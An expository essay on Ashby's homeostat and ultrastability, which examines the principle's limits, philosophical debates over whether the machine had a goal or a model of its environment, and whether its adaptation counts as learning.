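The wrongly wired automatic pilot resembles the two-variable system with $b$ fixed. Once the reversal has made the system unstable, its deviation doubles about every 1.7 units of time, and nothing inside it will change that. Ashby's contrast with the homeostat holds only when the observer compares the main variables. The pilot's main variables keep a single field, while the homeostat's pass through several and settle in one that lasts. If the observer includes all the homeostat's variables, switches among them, it also has one permanent field.

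Ashby thought this justified the name "ultrastable", because such a system can recover from an unstable arrangement as well as from a displacement. It also needs less adjustment by its maker. A mechanic has to connect an ordinary automatic pilot to the ailerons carefully, but Ashby claimed that an ultrastable one could safely be connected at random. He quantified the difference for a linear system, in which effects are proportional to causes. To stabilize a thousand variables directly, a designer must correctly adjust at least a thousand parameters at once, but an ultrastable system with the same number of main variables would require the designer to specify only about six things.

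The comparison is a fair measure of how much the designer has to know, which is what Ashby needed, because the genes cannot specify every connection in a brain. But it leaves out the work of running the machine, which still has to find suitable values for the thousand parameters by trial.

The search also accounts for conditions that nobody has listed. Every system depends on countless parameters that people take for granted, such as the absence of electric charge on a pendulum or of a drug in an animal's tissues. A designer who calculates a setting has to know about any of these that matter. An ultrastable system can find a stable setting without this knowledge because it tries each one under all the actual conditions. This is why the homeostat could accommodate the glass fibre.

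### What the principle does not guarantee

An ultrastable system can settle only if it has a stable setting to find, and some systems have none. If each variable in the two-variable example reinforced its own deviation with a strength of 0.6, instead of opposing it, the rates would be $0.6 \pm \sqrt{ab}$. At least one is positive whatever the value of $b$, so the switch would keep drawing new values for ever. Ashby quoted the same proviso from the American biologist H. S. Jennings, who had described how a single-celled animal keeps changing its behaviour until some condition relieves it from harm, "provided such a condition exists".

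A stable setting may also come too late. Ashby admitted that the principle "guarantees much less than it seems to", because "success at the millionth trial is equivalent to failure". At 2.5 seconds a trial, the homeostat would take about 29 days to make a million trials, which is too long for an animal that needs to stop its paw from burning.

The search can also stop at a poor setting. A field is terminal if the path from the system's present state avoids every critical state, even if most other paths do not. In an extreme case, the field has a resting state that only one path reaches. If the system is on that path, the switching stops, but almost any push will then send the variables out of bounds. Ashby acknowledged that, because of such cases, his simple statement of the principle was not strictly true. They were less of a problem for the homeostat, whose resting state was always at the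 centre.

Ashby gave two reasons why poor terminal fields should be uncommon. One is that they are less likely to end a search. A trial begins at the edge of the region, where the last failure left the system. Let $k$ be the proportion of starting points along that edge from which the variables stay inside. If the system is equally likely to start from any of them, $k$ is also the chance that the field will be terminal. If fields with $k = 0.25$ and fields with $k = 1$ turn up equally often, the system will keep four times as many of the second kind as of the first.

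The other reason is that small random disturbances continue after the search has ended and can destroy the field it found. Let $s$ be the chance that a terminal field survives one such disturbance. On average, it takes $1/(1-s)$ disturbances to destroy the field and restart the search. If one kind of field has a 0.5 chance of surviving and another has a 0.95 chance, the averages are 2 and 20. If both kinds turn up equally often, the system will have the sturdier kind about 91 per cent of the time in the long run. Sturdy fields tend to have their resting states well inside the region, where a small push does not carry the system to the edge. Ashby called this process "roughing it". It makes a sturdy field more likely but does not rule out a poor one, and it works only if the system can survive the disturbances that destroy poor fields.

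Ashby also had to assume that the critical states lie inside the limits of survival, so that the system starts to change while it can still recover. An animal spits out strychnine because it tastes bitter, but a tasteless poison causes no unusual stimulation, so the animal goes on chewing. In Ashby's terms, an essential variable is in danger but nothing has reached a critical state.

Di Paolo asked how an essential variable can go out of bounds without killing the organism, and in what sense the variable is essential if the organism survives. Placing the critical states inside the lethal limits answers the first question, because the system can then start switching before it dies. But this does not explain what sets the inner limits or keeps them in the right relation to the lethal ones. Di Paolo traced the problem to Ashby's decision to equate adaptation with staying alive.

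Well-placed limits do not help when the environment changes too abruptly. Ashby imagined connecting the homeostat to a relay that did nothing until the magnets reached one particular state, and then released a powerful spring that dragged them away from the centre. The machine would do nothing to avoid that state, because nothing unusual would happen as the magnets approached it. The slow loop can respond only to an essential variable that is already moving towards its limit, and in this case that movement would not begin until the spring was released and the damage had started.

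Ashby observed that animals fail in similar circumstances. A pike chasing minnows in an aquarium repeatedly struck a sheet of glass because it saw only clear water until its nose hit. A stalking cat gives its prey no sign of danger until the last possible moment, and people who poison vermin try to make the first dose lethal. Ashby wanted his artificial brain to fail where living brains fail, so he counted these cases in its favour. They are weak support for ultrastability in particular, because any creature that learned only from harm it had already begun to suffer would fail in the same way.

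The homeostat needed a delay between trials, and the two-variable example shows how precisely its length may have to be chosen. Suppose that the deviations have reached 45 and $-45$ degrees and the switch draws $b = 0.5$. Although this value is stable, $x_1$ first moves further out, to about 48 degrees, and returns inside the limit only after 0.77 units of time. With $b = 1$ it returns after about 0.52 units. If the switch checked the deviations after 0.6 units, it would keep $b = 1$ and discard $b = 0.5$, even though both values are stable.

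Longer trials avoid this mistake, but if the switch drew $-1$ again and held it for ten units of time, the deviations would grow about 55-fold, unless something broke first. The principle does not include a way to find the best trial length. Ashby conceded that little was known scientifically about the best length for an animal's trials, though he had little doubt that living things often missed success by giving up a trial too soon or by persisting with a useless one.

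## Did the homeostat have a goal, and where was it?

Ashby wrote that the homeostat "sought central positions", and he took the verb seriously enough to explain how an engineer could make such a system seek something else. In a passage on the control of aim, he described two alterations that give an ultrastable system a new goal without changing how it searches. These alterations help to locate the goal, because a component whose adjustment changes the goal must help determine it.

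### Changing what the system seeks

The more direct alteration is to move the critical states, the states at which a setting jumps. If they surround the region where some variable $x$ lies between 0 and 5, the system goes through its settings until one keeps $x$ in that region. If an engineer moves them to surround the region from 15 to 20, the same kind of search ends with $x$ between 15 and 20.

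The other alteration works on the information that reaches the system. Ashby imagined an ultrastable system $U$ that acts on an outside quantity $a$, while a device $R$ measures $a$ and sends $U$ a signal. The critical states stay at signal values of 0 and 10 throughout. When the device sends $5a - 20$, the signal is within its limits only if

$$0 \le 5a - 20 \le 10, \qquad\text{which means}\qquad 4 \le a \le 6.$$

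A setting that lets $a$ wander outside this range also sends the signal outside 0 to 10, and $U$ then discards the setting. The search ends when $a$ stays within one unit of 5, so Ashby called the system "5-seeking". If the device sends $5a + 5$ instead, the condition becomes

$$-1 \le a \le 1,$$

and the same system is "0-seeking". Nobody has touched $U$, which has the same settings and the same limits as before.

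The arithmetic gives a general rule. If the signal is $ka + b$, with $k$ positive, $U$ holds $a$ in the range

$$-\frac{b}{k} \le a \le \frac{10-b}{k}.$$

Changing the constant $b$ moves this range along the scale, and Ashby remarked that anything that controls $b$ controls the goal. The slope $k$ sets the tolerance, because the range is $10/k$ wide, which is two units when $k$ is 5 and half a unit when $k$ is 20. A device that sends $30 - 5a$ gives the same range as one that sends $5a - 20$, from 4 to 6, so the goal is the same, but the feedback has the opposite sign. A setting that worked with the old device may now fail, and $U$ may have to search again for one that reaches the same goal.

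Ashby also gave a more practical version, in which $U$ can move about and seeks bright light. A red filter in the path of the light blocks green light, so the system seeks red places and avoids green ones. A green filter reverses this. If a device converts temperature into light, the system seeks heat when hot places produce the bright signal and cold when cold places do.

Ashby applied the same reasoning to sex hormones. A change in the concentration of one substance in a mammal's blood can bring on elaborate behaviour, but he argued that the substance need not act on the brain in an elaborate way. Alternating between two levels would be enough. A parameter with two values gives a system two fields, however many variables it has, and the intricacy of the behaviour comes from the nervous system. He thought natural selection explained why the hormone brings on sexual behaviour in particular.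 This argument shows only that a simple cause could be enough. Ashby cited no measurements to show that hormones move critical states or alter a signal.

### When the signal is wrong

Suppose that $a$ is an animal's temperature on some scale, that the animal can live only while $a$ is between 4 and 6, and that the device should send $5a - 20$. If a fault makes it send $5a - 10$ instead, the system will hold $a$ between 2 and 4. The search stops and the signal is within its limits, but the animal is too cold to live. Nothing in $U$ distinguishes this from success, because $a$ affects $U$ only through the signal.

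A signal can also fail by never varying. If the device sends 5 whatever happens, every value of $a$ is acceptable and no setting is ever discarded. The tasteless poison is an example, since it gives the animal's nerves nothing unusual to respond to.

Ashby found a more dramatic case in a medical report by Boyd and Nie of a girl of seven who seemed otherwise healthy but could not feel pain. Before she was a year old, her parents had noticed that she did not cry when she hurt herself. When she was one, her arm looked crooked, and X-rays showed a recent fracture-dislocation. She had given no sign of it, and she showed no pain when the doctors set it without an anaesthetic. Three months later she had the same injury to her right elbow. At the seaside she crawled over rocks until she had torn the skin from her hands and knees. Several times her mother smelt burning flesh and found her leaning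 unconcernedly against the hot stove.

The girl's essential variables were the same as anyone else's, and burns were as bad for her as for other children, but she lacked a connection between the damage and any change in her behaviour. Ashby used the case to argue that a badly formed organism is defenceless in the same way as a badly formed ultrastable system. The case is also a reason to separate what is good for a system from what the system seeks. The limits on the signal determine what the system seeks, and this matches what is good for it only if the signal is reliable.

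This kind of error was possible in the homeostat too, but there was less room for it because the angle that was its essential variable also worked the relay. Suppose the constant current balancing the valve in one unit had drifted by as much as a 5-degree deviation of the magnet would produce. That unit's output would then have been zero when its magnet was 5 degrees off centre, and a stable setting would have brought the magnet to rest there. The relay would have closed at about 40 degrees on one side and 50 on the other. Anyone watching the dial would have said the machine was missing its goal, although it was still balancing its currents as before.

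### What the 45-degree relay stood for

The relay is the obvious candidate for a represented goal. It closed at the current corresponding to the 45-degree limit, and a stiffer relay would have widened that limit, much as turning a thermostat's dial changes the temperature. A relay that drifted would also have switched at the wrong angle, so it could be in error. Many philosophers regard the possibility of error as a mark of representation, since something that merely causes an effect cannot be mistaken.

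One difficulty is that a fuse meets much of this description. Its melting current corresponds to a limit, someone chose it for that reason, and the fuse can blow when it should not. Yet few people would say that a fuse represents a goal. Anyone who grants the relay a goal because of its closing current must either grant the fuse a small one or explain what else the relay has. The relay did lead to another setting, whereas a blown fuse only leaves a dead circuit. But that difference comes from the uniselector and the stable settings in its table, and it does not make the relay's closing current stand for anything more.

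The relay determined when a uniselector moved, but not which value replaced the old one. No part of the homeostat compared the available settings with a target before one of them took effect. A traveller looking for a railway station, by contrast, uses the station's position to choose between left and right at each corner.

There is a further problem, which is that the relay marked the wrong thing. Ashby said that the magnets sought the centre, but the relay would have accepted a magnet that came to rest at 30 degrees. The magnets returned to the centre because every current was zero there, so that under a stable setting it was the only place where they could rest. A steady outside push separates the two. Suppose that one unit opposes its own deviation with a strength of 0.6 and something pushes its magnet outwards at a constant 6 degrees per unit of time:

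$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -0.6x + 6 .$$

The magnet comes to rest where the right side is zero, at 10 degrees. It stays there for as long as the push lasts. The relay stays open, so the uniselector never switches to a setting that might be better. The push would have to exceed 27 to carry the magnet past the 45-degree limit.

The relay represented a limit, though only in the minimal sense that a thermostat's dial represents a temperature, and the machine used it to reject settings. Nothing in the homeostat represented the centre as a target. The machine's goal, as Ashby called it, was partly a limit he had built into the relays and partly the point at which the currents balanced.

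### Purpose as feedback

Five years before the homeostat worked, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) had also applied the language of goals to machines. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, they tried to make "purpose" respectable by tying it to negative feedback. They proposed to study objects from outside, through their inputs and outputs, and to classify their behaviour. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy, and active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition. They held that a torpedo that homes on its target is purposeful in itself, but denied that every machine is. A roulette wheel is designed for purposelessness, and a clock, though made for a purpose, runs in an orderly way towards no final condition.

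They used the word "teleological" only for purposeful behaviour controlled by the remaining difference between the present state and the goal. A snake may strike at a frog too fast for any further signal from the frog to correct the movement, so its strike is purposeful but not teleological in their sense. They also thought that feedback could fail. A machine that follows a moving light may overshoot, overcorrect and swing ever more widely until it misses the light altogether. They compared this with patients with cerebellar disease, whose hands shake more and more as they carry a glass of water to their mouths.

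By this classification, the homeostat changed from one kind of machine to another while it ran. Under a stable setting, any displacement of the magnets produced currents that brought them back, which is teleological behaviour. When Ashby reversed a connection, the feedback became positive and the machine moved away from the supposed goal. Once a magnet had moved far enough to trigger the uniselector, the steps did not depend on how far or in what direction it had gone, so the choice of the next setting looks more like the roulette wheel than the torpedo. Rosenblueth and colleagues had no separate category for a device that uses an undirected process to produce a directed one.

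The philosopher Richard Taylor thought that their definitions were too broad. His *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (Taylor, 1950) pointed out that if behaviour is any change of an object with respect to its surroundings, a static object behaves whenever the things around it move. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same October 1950 issue of *Philosophy of Science* with *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, protesting that he emphatically objected to almost everything in their paper. The objection about static objects is easy to answer, since only active behaviour can be purposeful and a stone in a stream supplies no energy.

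Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate thing without tacitly bringing in human purposes. This objection is harder to answer. People say that a torpedo's goal is the ship because they know what torpedoes are for. Taylor then proposed that purposive behaviour requires a desire for some future state and a belief that the behaviour will help to bring it about. The belief may be tacit. For example, a man whose chair collapses under him may be said to have believed that it would hold. The homeostat had no beliefs or desires in any ordinary sense, so on this account it had no purpose.

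A partial reply is that an observer who knew nothing of Ashby's intentions could find out which conditions the machine kept and which it left by pushing the magnets and reversing the connections. A runaway drives a magnet toward the end of its swing, but the machine does not stay in that condition, whereas it does stay near the centre.

But the evidence would fit several descriptions of the goal. The homeostat kept its magnets within 45 degrees, kept its output currents small and kept its relays open. These conditions occur together in a sound machine, but they did not in the drifted unit. Ashby would have called that unit faulty because he was interested in magnets, while someone interested in currents would have called it successful. The machine's behaviour does not show which of them is right, so Taylor's doubt remains, at least about the exact content of the goal.

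### A purpose that nobody put there?

Wiener later called Ashby's idea of an "unpurposeful random mechanism which seeks for its own purpose" one of the great philosophical contributions of the day, in *Progress and Entropy*, a chapter of *The Human Use of Human Beings*. In his account, a machine of haphazard structure has some conditions near equilibrium, which last, and others far from it, which soon pass. An observer who arrives later mostly sees the lasting ones, so the machine looks purposeful because its purposeless conditions have already passed.

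Durability alone, however, cannot separate the interesting cases of purpose from the trivial ones. By that standard, the most purposeful condition would be the complete running down of everything, which Wiener called the "great trivial purpose of maximum entropy" and said would outlast every other purpose in the long run. A homeostat with the power off is also very durable. Wiener also mentioned parts that work together according to a more or less meaningful pattern, but he did not define the pattern. Earlier in the same chapter he had called words such as "life", "purpose" and "soul" grossly inadequate to precise scientific thinking, so it is hard to know how literally to take the compliment.

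Wiener's description is also only half true of the machine. The random values on the uniselectors were unpurposeful, but the limits and the length of each trial were set with a purpose. Wiener went on to describe a machine "designed to avoid certain pitfalls of breakdown" that will look for purposes it can fulfil, and someone has to decide what counts as a breakdown.

Some philosophers consider this point decisive. Hans Jonas, who wrote on the difference between organisms and machines, accused the cyberneticians of confusing serving a purpose with having one. A torpedo serves the purposes of the navy that fires it, but it does not matter to the torpedo whether it hits. Enactivism, a school that explains mind through the activity by which living things keep themselves going, took up this line of thought. *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (Di Paolo, 2005) is a central text. On this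 view, an autonomous system generates its own norms, the standards by which things can go well or badly for it, because its own activity defines and preserves its identity. The homeostat's norm would then belong to Ashby, because he chose the 45 degrees.

In *Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition*, Šekrst (2026) mainly examines whether fungal threads, which have no nervous system, can have a simple kind of cognition, but she also defends Ashby against a related charge. She notes that Barandiaran and Moreno, following Jonas, criticised Rosenblueth and colleagues for reducing purpose to outward behaviour and leaving out any purpose intrinsic to the system. She argues that Ashby's essential variables already provide for intrinsic purpose, because they are internal to the system and the system reorganises itself when one of them passes its threshold. On her account, the system therefore regulates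 itself by its own criteria of viability rather than merely reacting to an external goal.

This answers the charge that Ashby looked only at outward behaviour, since the critical states are set inside the system. It answers Di Paolo's objection less well, because "internal" can refer to where a limit is or to where it came from. The homeostat's relays were inside the cabinet, but Ashby had put them there. Šekrst defines norms by what they do and says that her definition is compatible with several accounts of how they arise. When she combines the two traditions, she says that autopoiesis, an organism's continuous production of itself, generates the limits, and that ultrastability reorganises the system when regulation fails. Even that combination is open to dispute, since Bich and Arnellos, in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy and Organizational Biology*, accept that the two theories share some terminology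 but deny that autopoietic theory rests on Ashby's.

A defender of the homeostat can point out that animals did not choose their limits either. Ashby wrote that genes must define the essential variables, among other things, and natural selection shaped the genes. If the 45-degree limit doesn't count as a goal because it came from outside the machine, then a kitten's dislike of burning doesn't seem to count either.

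On the enactive view, the kitten's limits have a second basis that the homeostat's lacked. Too much heat destroys the tissue the kitten is made of, including the nerves that would have moved it away. The homeostat's survival did not depend on keeping its magnets within limits. If it never found a stable setting, its uniselectors would keep stepping, and its cabinet, valves and relays would remain intact. The angle of a magnet was an essential variable because Ashby decided to treat it as one.

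An engineer could easily make the homeostat's continued working depend on its balance, by wiring it to burn out its power supply whenever a magnet stayed beyond 45 degrees for a minute. Most enactivists would probably still deny that it had a purpose of its own, because it would not make or repair any of its parts. That position is consistent, but it changes the question from goal-seeking to what it is to be alive. For the narrower question about goal-seeking, it is enough that Ashby's homeostat had limits that governed its behaviour and no stake in keeping to them.

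### Two tests from outside

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance offers a way around the search for the goal's location. An observer treats a thing as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those desires. Dennett thought that if such predictions are reliable and hard to do without, there is no deeper fact about whether the thing really has those beliefs and desires.

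Assuming that the homeostat "wants" its magnets in the centre predicts its behaviour moderately well. Without knowing a single value on the uniselectors, an observer can predict that the magnets will usually end up there after a push, a reversed connection or a glass fibre. The same assumption predicts badly what happens on the way. A rational agent that wanted the centre would act when a magnet first began to run away, but the homeostat does nothing new until 45 degrees. A rational agent would also have some reason to prefer one setting to another, which the homeostat lacks. An observer who knew the wiring and the positions of all eight variables could predict every step, so the assumption is a convenience for people who lack that information, whereas for a cat it would be more than a convenience because nobody can list the cat's wiring.

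In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Zachary Kenton and colleagues proposed a test for agency that depends less on the observer's convenience. Roughly, an agent is a system that would adapt its policy (the rule linking situations to actions) if its actions influenced the world differently. In the homeostat, the signs and strengths of the connections that the uniselectors control serve as the policy.

Ashby's reversal experiments come close to this test, and the homeostat passed when its uniselector compensated for the reversed connection. The wrongly wired automatic pilot fails. However, the result depends on where the observer draws the system's boundary. A mechanic who noticed the fault would rewire the pilot, so the pilot and the mechanic together pass. The four magnets with fixed connections likewise fail on their own but pass once the relays and uniselectors are included. If anything in the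 homeostat counts as an agent under this definition, it is the whole machine, including its slow loop.

Varying the effects by different amounts also helps to identify the goal. In the earlier example with two variables, the environment set $a$ and a switch set $b$, and the deviations changed at the rates $-0.6 \pm \sqrt{ab}$. Suppose that the system is stable with $a = -1$ and $b = 1$, and that $a$ then changes to 0.3. The slower of the two rates becomes

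$$-0.6 + \sqrt{0.3} \approx -0.05,$$

so a deviation may take more than eleven times as long to die away as it did before. Changing $b$ to $-1$ would restore the old rate. An agent that wanted its variables back at the centre promptly would make the change. The ultrastable system keeps $b = 1$, because small deviations still shrink and nothing reaches the limit. Its policy adapts to changes that drive it out of bounds and ignores changes that merely make it slow, which is what one would expect of a system whose only standard is a limit.

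### Did it contain a model of its environment?

Ashby's later work might seem to imply that the homeostat, if it was a good regulator, held a model of its environment. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, claimed to have shown that making models is compulsory rather than optional. They concluded that a living brain, so far as it regulates successfully and efficiently for survival, must learn by forming models of its environment.

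Their theorem concerns a system, whose events they called $S$, and a regulator, whose events they called $R$. Together these determine an outcome $Z$. In one of their examples, a hunter shoots at a passing pheasant: $S$ covers the bird and the gun, $R$ covers what happens in the hunter's brain, and the outcome depends on both. They measured success by the *entropy* of the outcomes,

$$H(Z) = -\sum_k p(z_k)\log p(z_k),$$

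which is zero if the outcome is always the same and grows as the outcomes become more varied. The best regulator is the one that makes $H(Z)$ as small as possible.

A smaller example makes the proof easier to follow. Suppose a room is cold or hot with equal probability, the regulator can heat or cool it, and the result is comfortable if the action opposes the weather. A regulator that tosses a coin produces comfort half the time, so the entropy of the result is 1 bit. One that always heats a cold room but tosses a coin in a hot one produces comfort three times out of four, which reduces the entropy to 0.81 bits. One that always heats a cold room and always cools a hot one produces comfort every time, so the entropy is zero.

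Conant and Ashby first proved that, for any given event in the system, all the responses an optimal regulator might make must lead to the same outcome. If two responses led to different outcomes, one could shift a little probability from one response to the other and make the outcomes less equally likely. That always lowers the entropy, so the regulator would not have been optimal. Because all the possible responses to an event lead to the same outcome, one can keep a single response for each event and drop the rest without changing the outcome. This leaves a *mapping*, a rule that assigns one response to every event in the system. The simplest optimal regulator follows such a rule, and is a "model" in this sense.

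The proof is short and sound, but the result is much weaker than the title suggests. A rule that assigns the same response to every event is also a mapping. If heating were right in all weathers, a regulator that always heated would be optimal, and it would count as a model of the room even if it took no information from it. Minimal entropy does not guarantee a good result either. A regulator that always cooled a cold room and heated a hot one could produce constant discomfort with zero entropy. Conant and Ashby knew that the word "model" was hard to pin down. They admitted that it might seem possible to make practically any claim true by adjusting the definitions, but they believed their own case was worth stating.

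The best argument that the homeostat contains a model comes from how it compensates for its environment. In the two-variable example, where $a$ is 1 or $-1$, the search always ends with $b$ opposite in sign to $a$, so an observer could infer the sign of the environment's effect from the switch alone. Picking one of the two stable values of $b$ for each value of $a$ gives the kind of mapping the theorem describes.

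This does not show that the machine held a model in any richer sense. The theorem applies to regulators that are already optimal, but the homeostat stopped at the first setting that kept it in bounds, which might be a poor one. The relation between setting and environment did not exist during the search, and afterward no part of the machine used the switch's position as information about the environment, for instance to predict the effect of another change. Even a model of the environment would not be a represented goal. The person who applies the theorem decides which outcomes to distinguish, and the regulator need not contain any description of the outcome it produces.

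Conant and Ashby were rather critical of machines of the homeostat's type. They distinguished regulation by error, which begins only when something has already gone wrong, from regulation by cause, and called the former "primitive and demonstrably inferior". A cow's brain has a centre that generates more heat once its blood has cooled, but normally the skin senses the cold air and the cow starts to warm itself before that happens. In an experiment they described, a stream of ice-cold air raised the temperature in a cow's brain without first lowering it. Only regulation by cause can in principle reduce the entropy of the outcome to zero. The homeostat's relays responded only to large errors.

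In 1976, the engineers Bruce Francis and W. Murray Wonham published a result that gives "model" a more specific meaning. They showed that, in a broad class of control systems, a regulator that cancels a persistent disturbance exactly, and still does so when its parameters vary slightly, must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance. To cancel a constant push, the regulator needs a component that accumulates past error. The homeostat's simplified equation has no such component, so the steady push in the earlier example left the magnet at 10 degrees.

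In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Nathaniel Virgo and colleagues (2025) showed that whenever an agent can perform a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to what it senses. The observer supplies this model, and it may be trivial, which is how they explain machines that perform a task with no apparent model. One could interpret a uniselector's position as the belief that its present setting suits the environment, and each step as giving up that belief. This interpretation is consistent with everything the homeostat did, and it includes no belief about why the last setting failed.

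## Did the homeostat learn?

The homeostat kept no record of why a setting had failed, but an animal can also learn to avoid something without knowing what was wrong with it. Ashby claimed only "rudimentary" learning and memory for his machine. He did not propose a theory of either, because such a theory would have to account for all the facts and his book was about adaptation. He remarked that "learning" and "memory" had almost as many definitions as authors. Most definitions included the idea that a past experience changes how an organism behaves later. But that would also cover a motor car that behaves differently after an accident, so most psychologists counted a change as learning only if the later behaviour was better adapted than the earlier.

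Ashby's evidence was an experiment with three units joined in a ring. Unit 1 affected unit 2 through a uniselector, unit 2 affected unit 3 through a hand control, and a fixed connection made magnet 1 move the opposite way to magnet 3. At first, when the operator pushed magnet 1 down, magnets 2 and 3 followed it, and magnet 3 then drove magnet 1 back up. Ashby reversed the hand-controlled connection, so that a push on magnet 1 came back round the ring as a further push in the same direction. The uniselector then changed its setting until the ring was stable again. When the operator next pushed magnet 1 down, magnet 2 moved up.

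The signs of the three connections, in the order 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, show what had happened. Before the reversal, just after it and at the end of the search, their products were

$$(+)(+)(-) = -, \qquad (+)(-)(-) = +, \qquad (-)(-)(-) = - .$$

When the product of the connections round the ring is negative, a disturbance returns reversed. When it is positive, the disturbance returns in the same direction and keeps growing if the connections are strong enough, as they were here. Ashby had changed one sign and the uniselector had changed another. He had compared the simpler reversal, with two units, to a rat that has learned to find food down the right fork of a maze and then has to learn to take the left. He saw the ring's behaviour as an elementary form of how a nervous system reorganises itself after an experimenter changes an animal's environment.

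By the psychologists' definition, this is learning. The old setting did not suit the reversed connection, and the reversal led to a new one that did. Ashby also saw memory here, because further pushes would produce the same new pattern. The setting lasts without practice because a uniselector stays where it last stopped.

### Training by punishment

Ashby also trained the homeostat, so he had to define punishment and reward in his own terms. Punishment is stimulation intense enough to make step-functions in the nervous system jump to new values. Reward usually means supplying something, such as food or escape, whose absence would act as a punishment. Ashby knew that this account was incomplete. In experiments, thirsty dogs whose gullets opened to the outside drank roughly the amount of water they needed and then stopped, although none of it had reached their stomachs. Some unknown mechanism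 had made them stop before their bodies gained any water. He put such complications aside, dealt only with training by pain, and assumed that reward was not essentially different.

Ashby joined three units and acted as the trainer himself. His rule was that when he pushed magnet 1, magnet 2 had to move the opposite way. If it did not, he would punish the machine by forcing magnet 3 to an extreme position, beyond the limit at which a setting changes. On the first test, magnet 2 moved the same way as magnet 1, so he forced magnet 3 over and the uniselector values changed. The same thing happened on the second test, and he punished the machine again. On the third, magnet 2 moved the opposite way, so he left magnet 3 alone. Magnet 2 also moved the opposite way on the fourth and fifth tests.

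The speed of this is unremarkable, since a search would succeed within two new settings three times out of four if half the available settings gave the required response. It is more interesting that the forbidden movement need not have upset the machine by itself. Ashby made it harmful by following it with something that did. A trainer can likewise punish any response he can observe by driving the machine past its limits. The search will then stop only at settings that pass his tests, even though no part of the machine has to represent the rule.

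### Why training needs feedback

Ashby argued that every training experiment contains a feedback loop that runs through the trainer. People overlook this because the experimenter both decides the rules beforehand and carries them out during the session. While carrying them out, he is a working part of the experiment, and an obedient assistant who knew nothing of its purpose could replace him. An apparatus could also do the job; a sheet of glass served as the trainer for the pike that chased minnows.

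If an owner punishes a house-dog whenever it jumps into a chair, the punishment is likely to alter the connections in the dog's brain that led to the jump. Connections that keep the dog on the floor bring no punishment, so they last. Ashby pointed out that stopping the punishment after the right action matters as much as giving it after the wrong one. If the owner hit the dog whatever it did, no arrangement of its connections would last.

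In the homeostat, the loop ran from magnets 1 and 2 through Ashby to magnet 3 and back into the machine. When a setting produced the forbidden movement, his rule required him to drive magnet 3 out of bounds. Anyone who saw an inanimate system do this would call it unstable. Ashby concluded that saying a trainer has punished an animal means that the whole system, including the trainer, has a setting that makes it unstable.

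G. C. Grindley trained guinea-pigs by sounding a buzzer and giving them carrot if they turned their heads to the right, but not if they turned to the left. Ashby contrasted this with the conditioning experiments of the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov, which have the same apparent sequence of buzzer, response and food. Pavlov fixed every stimulus before the session began, so there was no loop from the dog's response back to the food. Psychologists already distinguished conditioning from "instrumental" learning, in which the animal's action brings about the result. Ashby argued that the difference was more than verbal, because anyone could find it by examining how the experiment was connected.

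An experiment by Elmer Culler and colleagues supported him. They shocked a dog's leg and sounded a tone, and after a few sessions the tone alone made the dog struggle and draw back its leg. They then added feedback by shocking the dog only if it did not raise its foot at the tone. The struggling soon narrowed to a neat bend of the leg.

The same experiment exposes a gap in Ashby's account. During the first stage, nothing the dog did could prevent the shock. If the shock was strong enough to reach the critical states, an ultrastable system would have kept changing its settings throughout the sessions, since no setting could prevent the shock. The dog instead acquired a regular response to the tone. Pavlov's dogs raise a similar difficulty. An ultrastable system changes its settings only when an essential variable goes out of bounds, and a buzzer followed by food need not cause that. The homeostat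 could learn to avoid a consequence that depended on its own behaviour, but it could not learn that one event regularly follows another.

### Success all at once

Ashby acknowledged that the homeostat, unlike an animal, did not improve gradually. A puppy becomes steadier on its legs day by day, and a child's education improves year by year. In the one-unit experiment that took four steps to find a stable setting, the homeostat's first three trials were complete failures and the fourth was a complete success.

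Averaging learning records across many animals can hide this difference. Suppose a thousand homeostats each have a 50% chance of finding a stable setting at every trial. On average, 500 will have succeeded after one trial, 750 after two and 875 after three. The total rises smoothly even though no single machine improves gradually. An observer therefore has to follow individual puppies to show that they learn differently.

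Learning can be sudden, as when people sometimes remember a name after hearing it once, so the machine's sudden success does not rule out learning. A more serious objection is that it gained so little from its failures. Ashby's definition of trial and error, in the same book, requires each new trial to be merely different from the last, with no special relation to it and no tendency to be better. If the draws are independent, a machine that has failed a hundred times is no more likely to succeed at the next trial than one that has just started.

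The uniselector stepped through its positions in a fixed order, which delayed any return to a failed one and gave the homeostat a small advantage over such a machine. If a setting has failed and 12 of the other 24 positions would work, the chance of success is 50 per cent at the first step. After three more failures it is 12 in 21, or about 57 per cent, although the failures don't indicate which of the remaining positions would work. The homeostat avoided its earlier failures because of how the switch was built, whereas an animal that did the same might seem to remember them.

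### What it lost by adapting again

The second difference Ashby admitted is that a homeostat usually loses an old adaptation when it makes a new one, whereas a child can learn what two times three is without forgetting two times two. If a homeostat adapts to one environment, A, then to another, B, and the operator then restores A, the machine usually has to start again. Its second adaptation to A does not tend to be faster than the first.

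Each uniselector's position determined how its unit currently behaved, and it was also the only trace of what the machine had been through, so moving to a new position erased that trace. To keep its old adaptation, an animal would need somewhere to store it while behaving differently and some way to bring it back when the old conditions returned, and the homeostat had neither.

Psychologists have measured faster relearning since the 1880s, when Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of nonsense syllables and found that a list he had apparently forgotten took less time to learn again. The homeostat could even be slower the second time. Suppose again that a single uniselector has just one position that suits A, which a search finds after 12.5 steps on average. Once the switch has found it, the environment changes to B, which 12 of the other 24 positions suit. The switch will reach one of them after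 about two steps. If A then returns, the switch has to go almost all the way round to get back to its old position, because it cannot step backwards. This takes about 23 steps.

This limits how much weight one can put on Asaro's claim that Ashby's insight was to derive a "general purpose learning mechanism" from homeostasis. He means that an organism free to search at random through its possible actions could find ways to maintain its critical conditions, even when "malicious experimenters" disturb it. The mechanism is general in that nobody has to tailor it to the disturbance. But a creature that had to give up most of what it knew whenever it met something new could not build up much knowledge.

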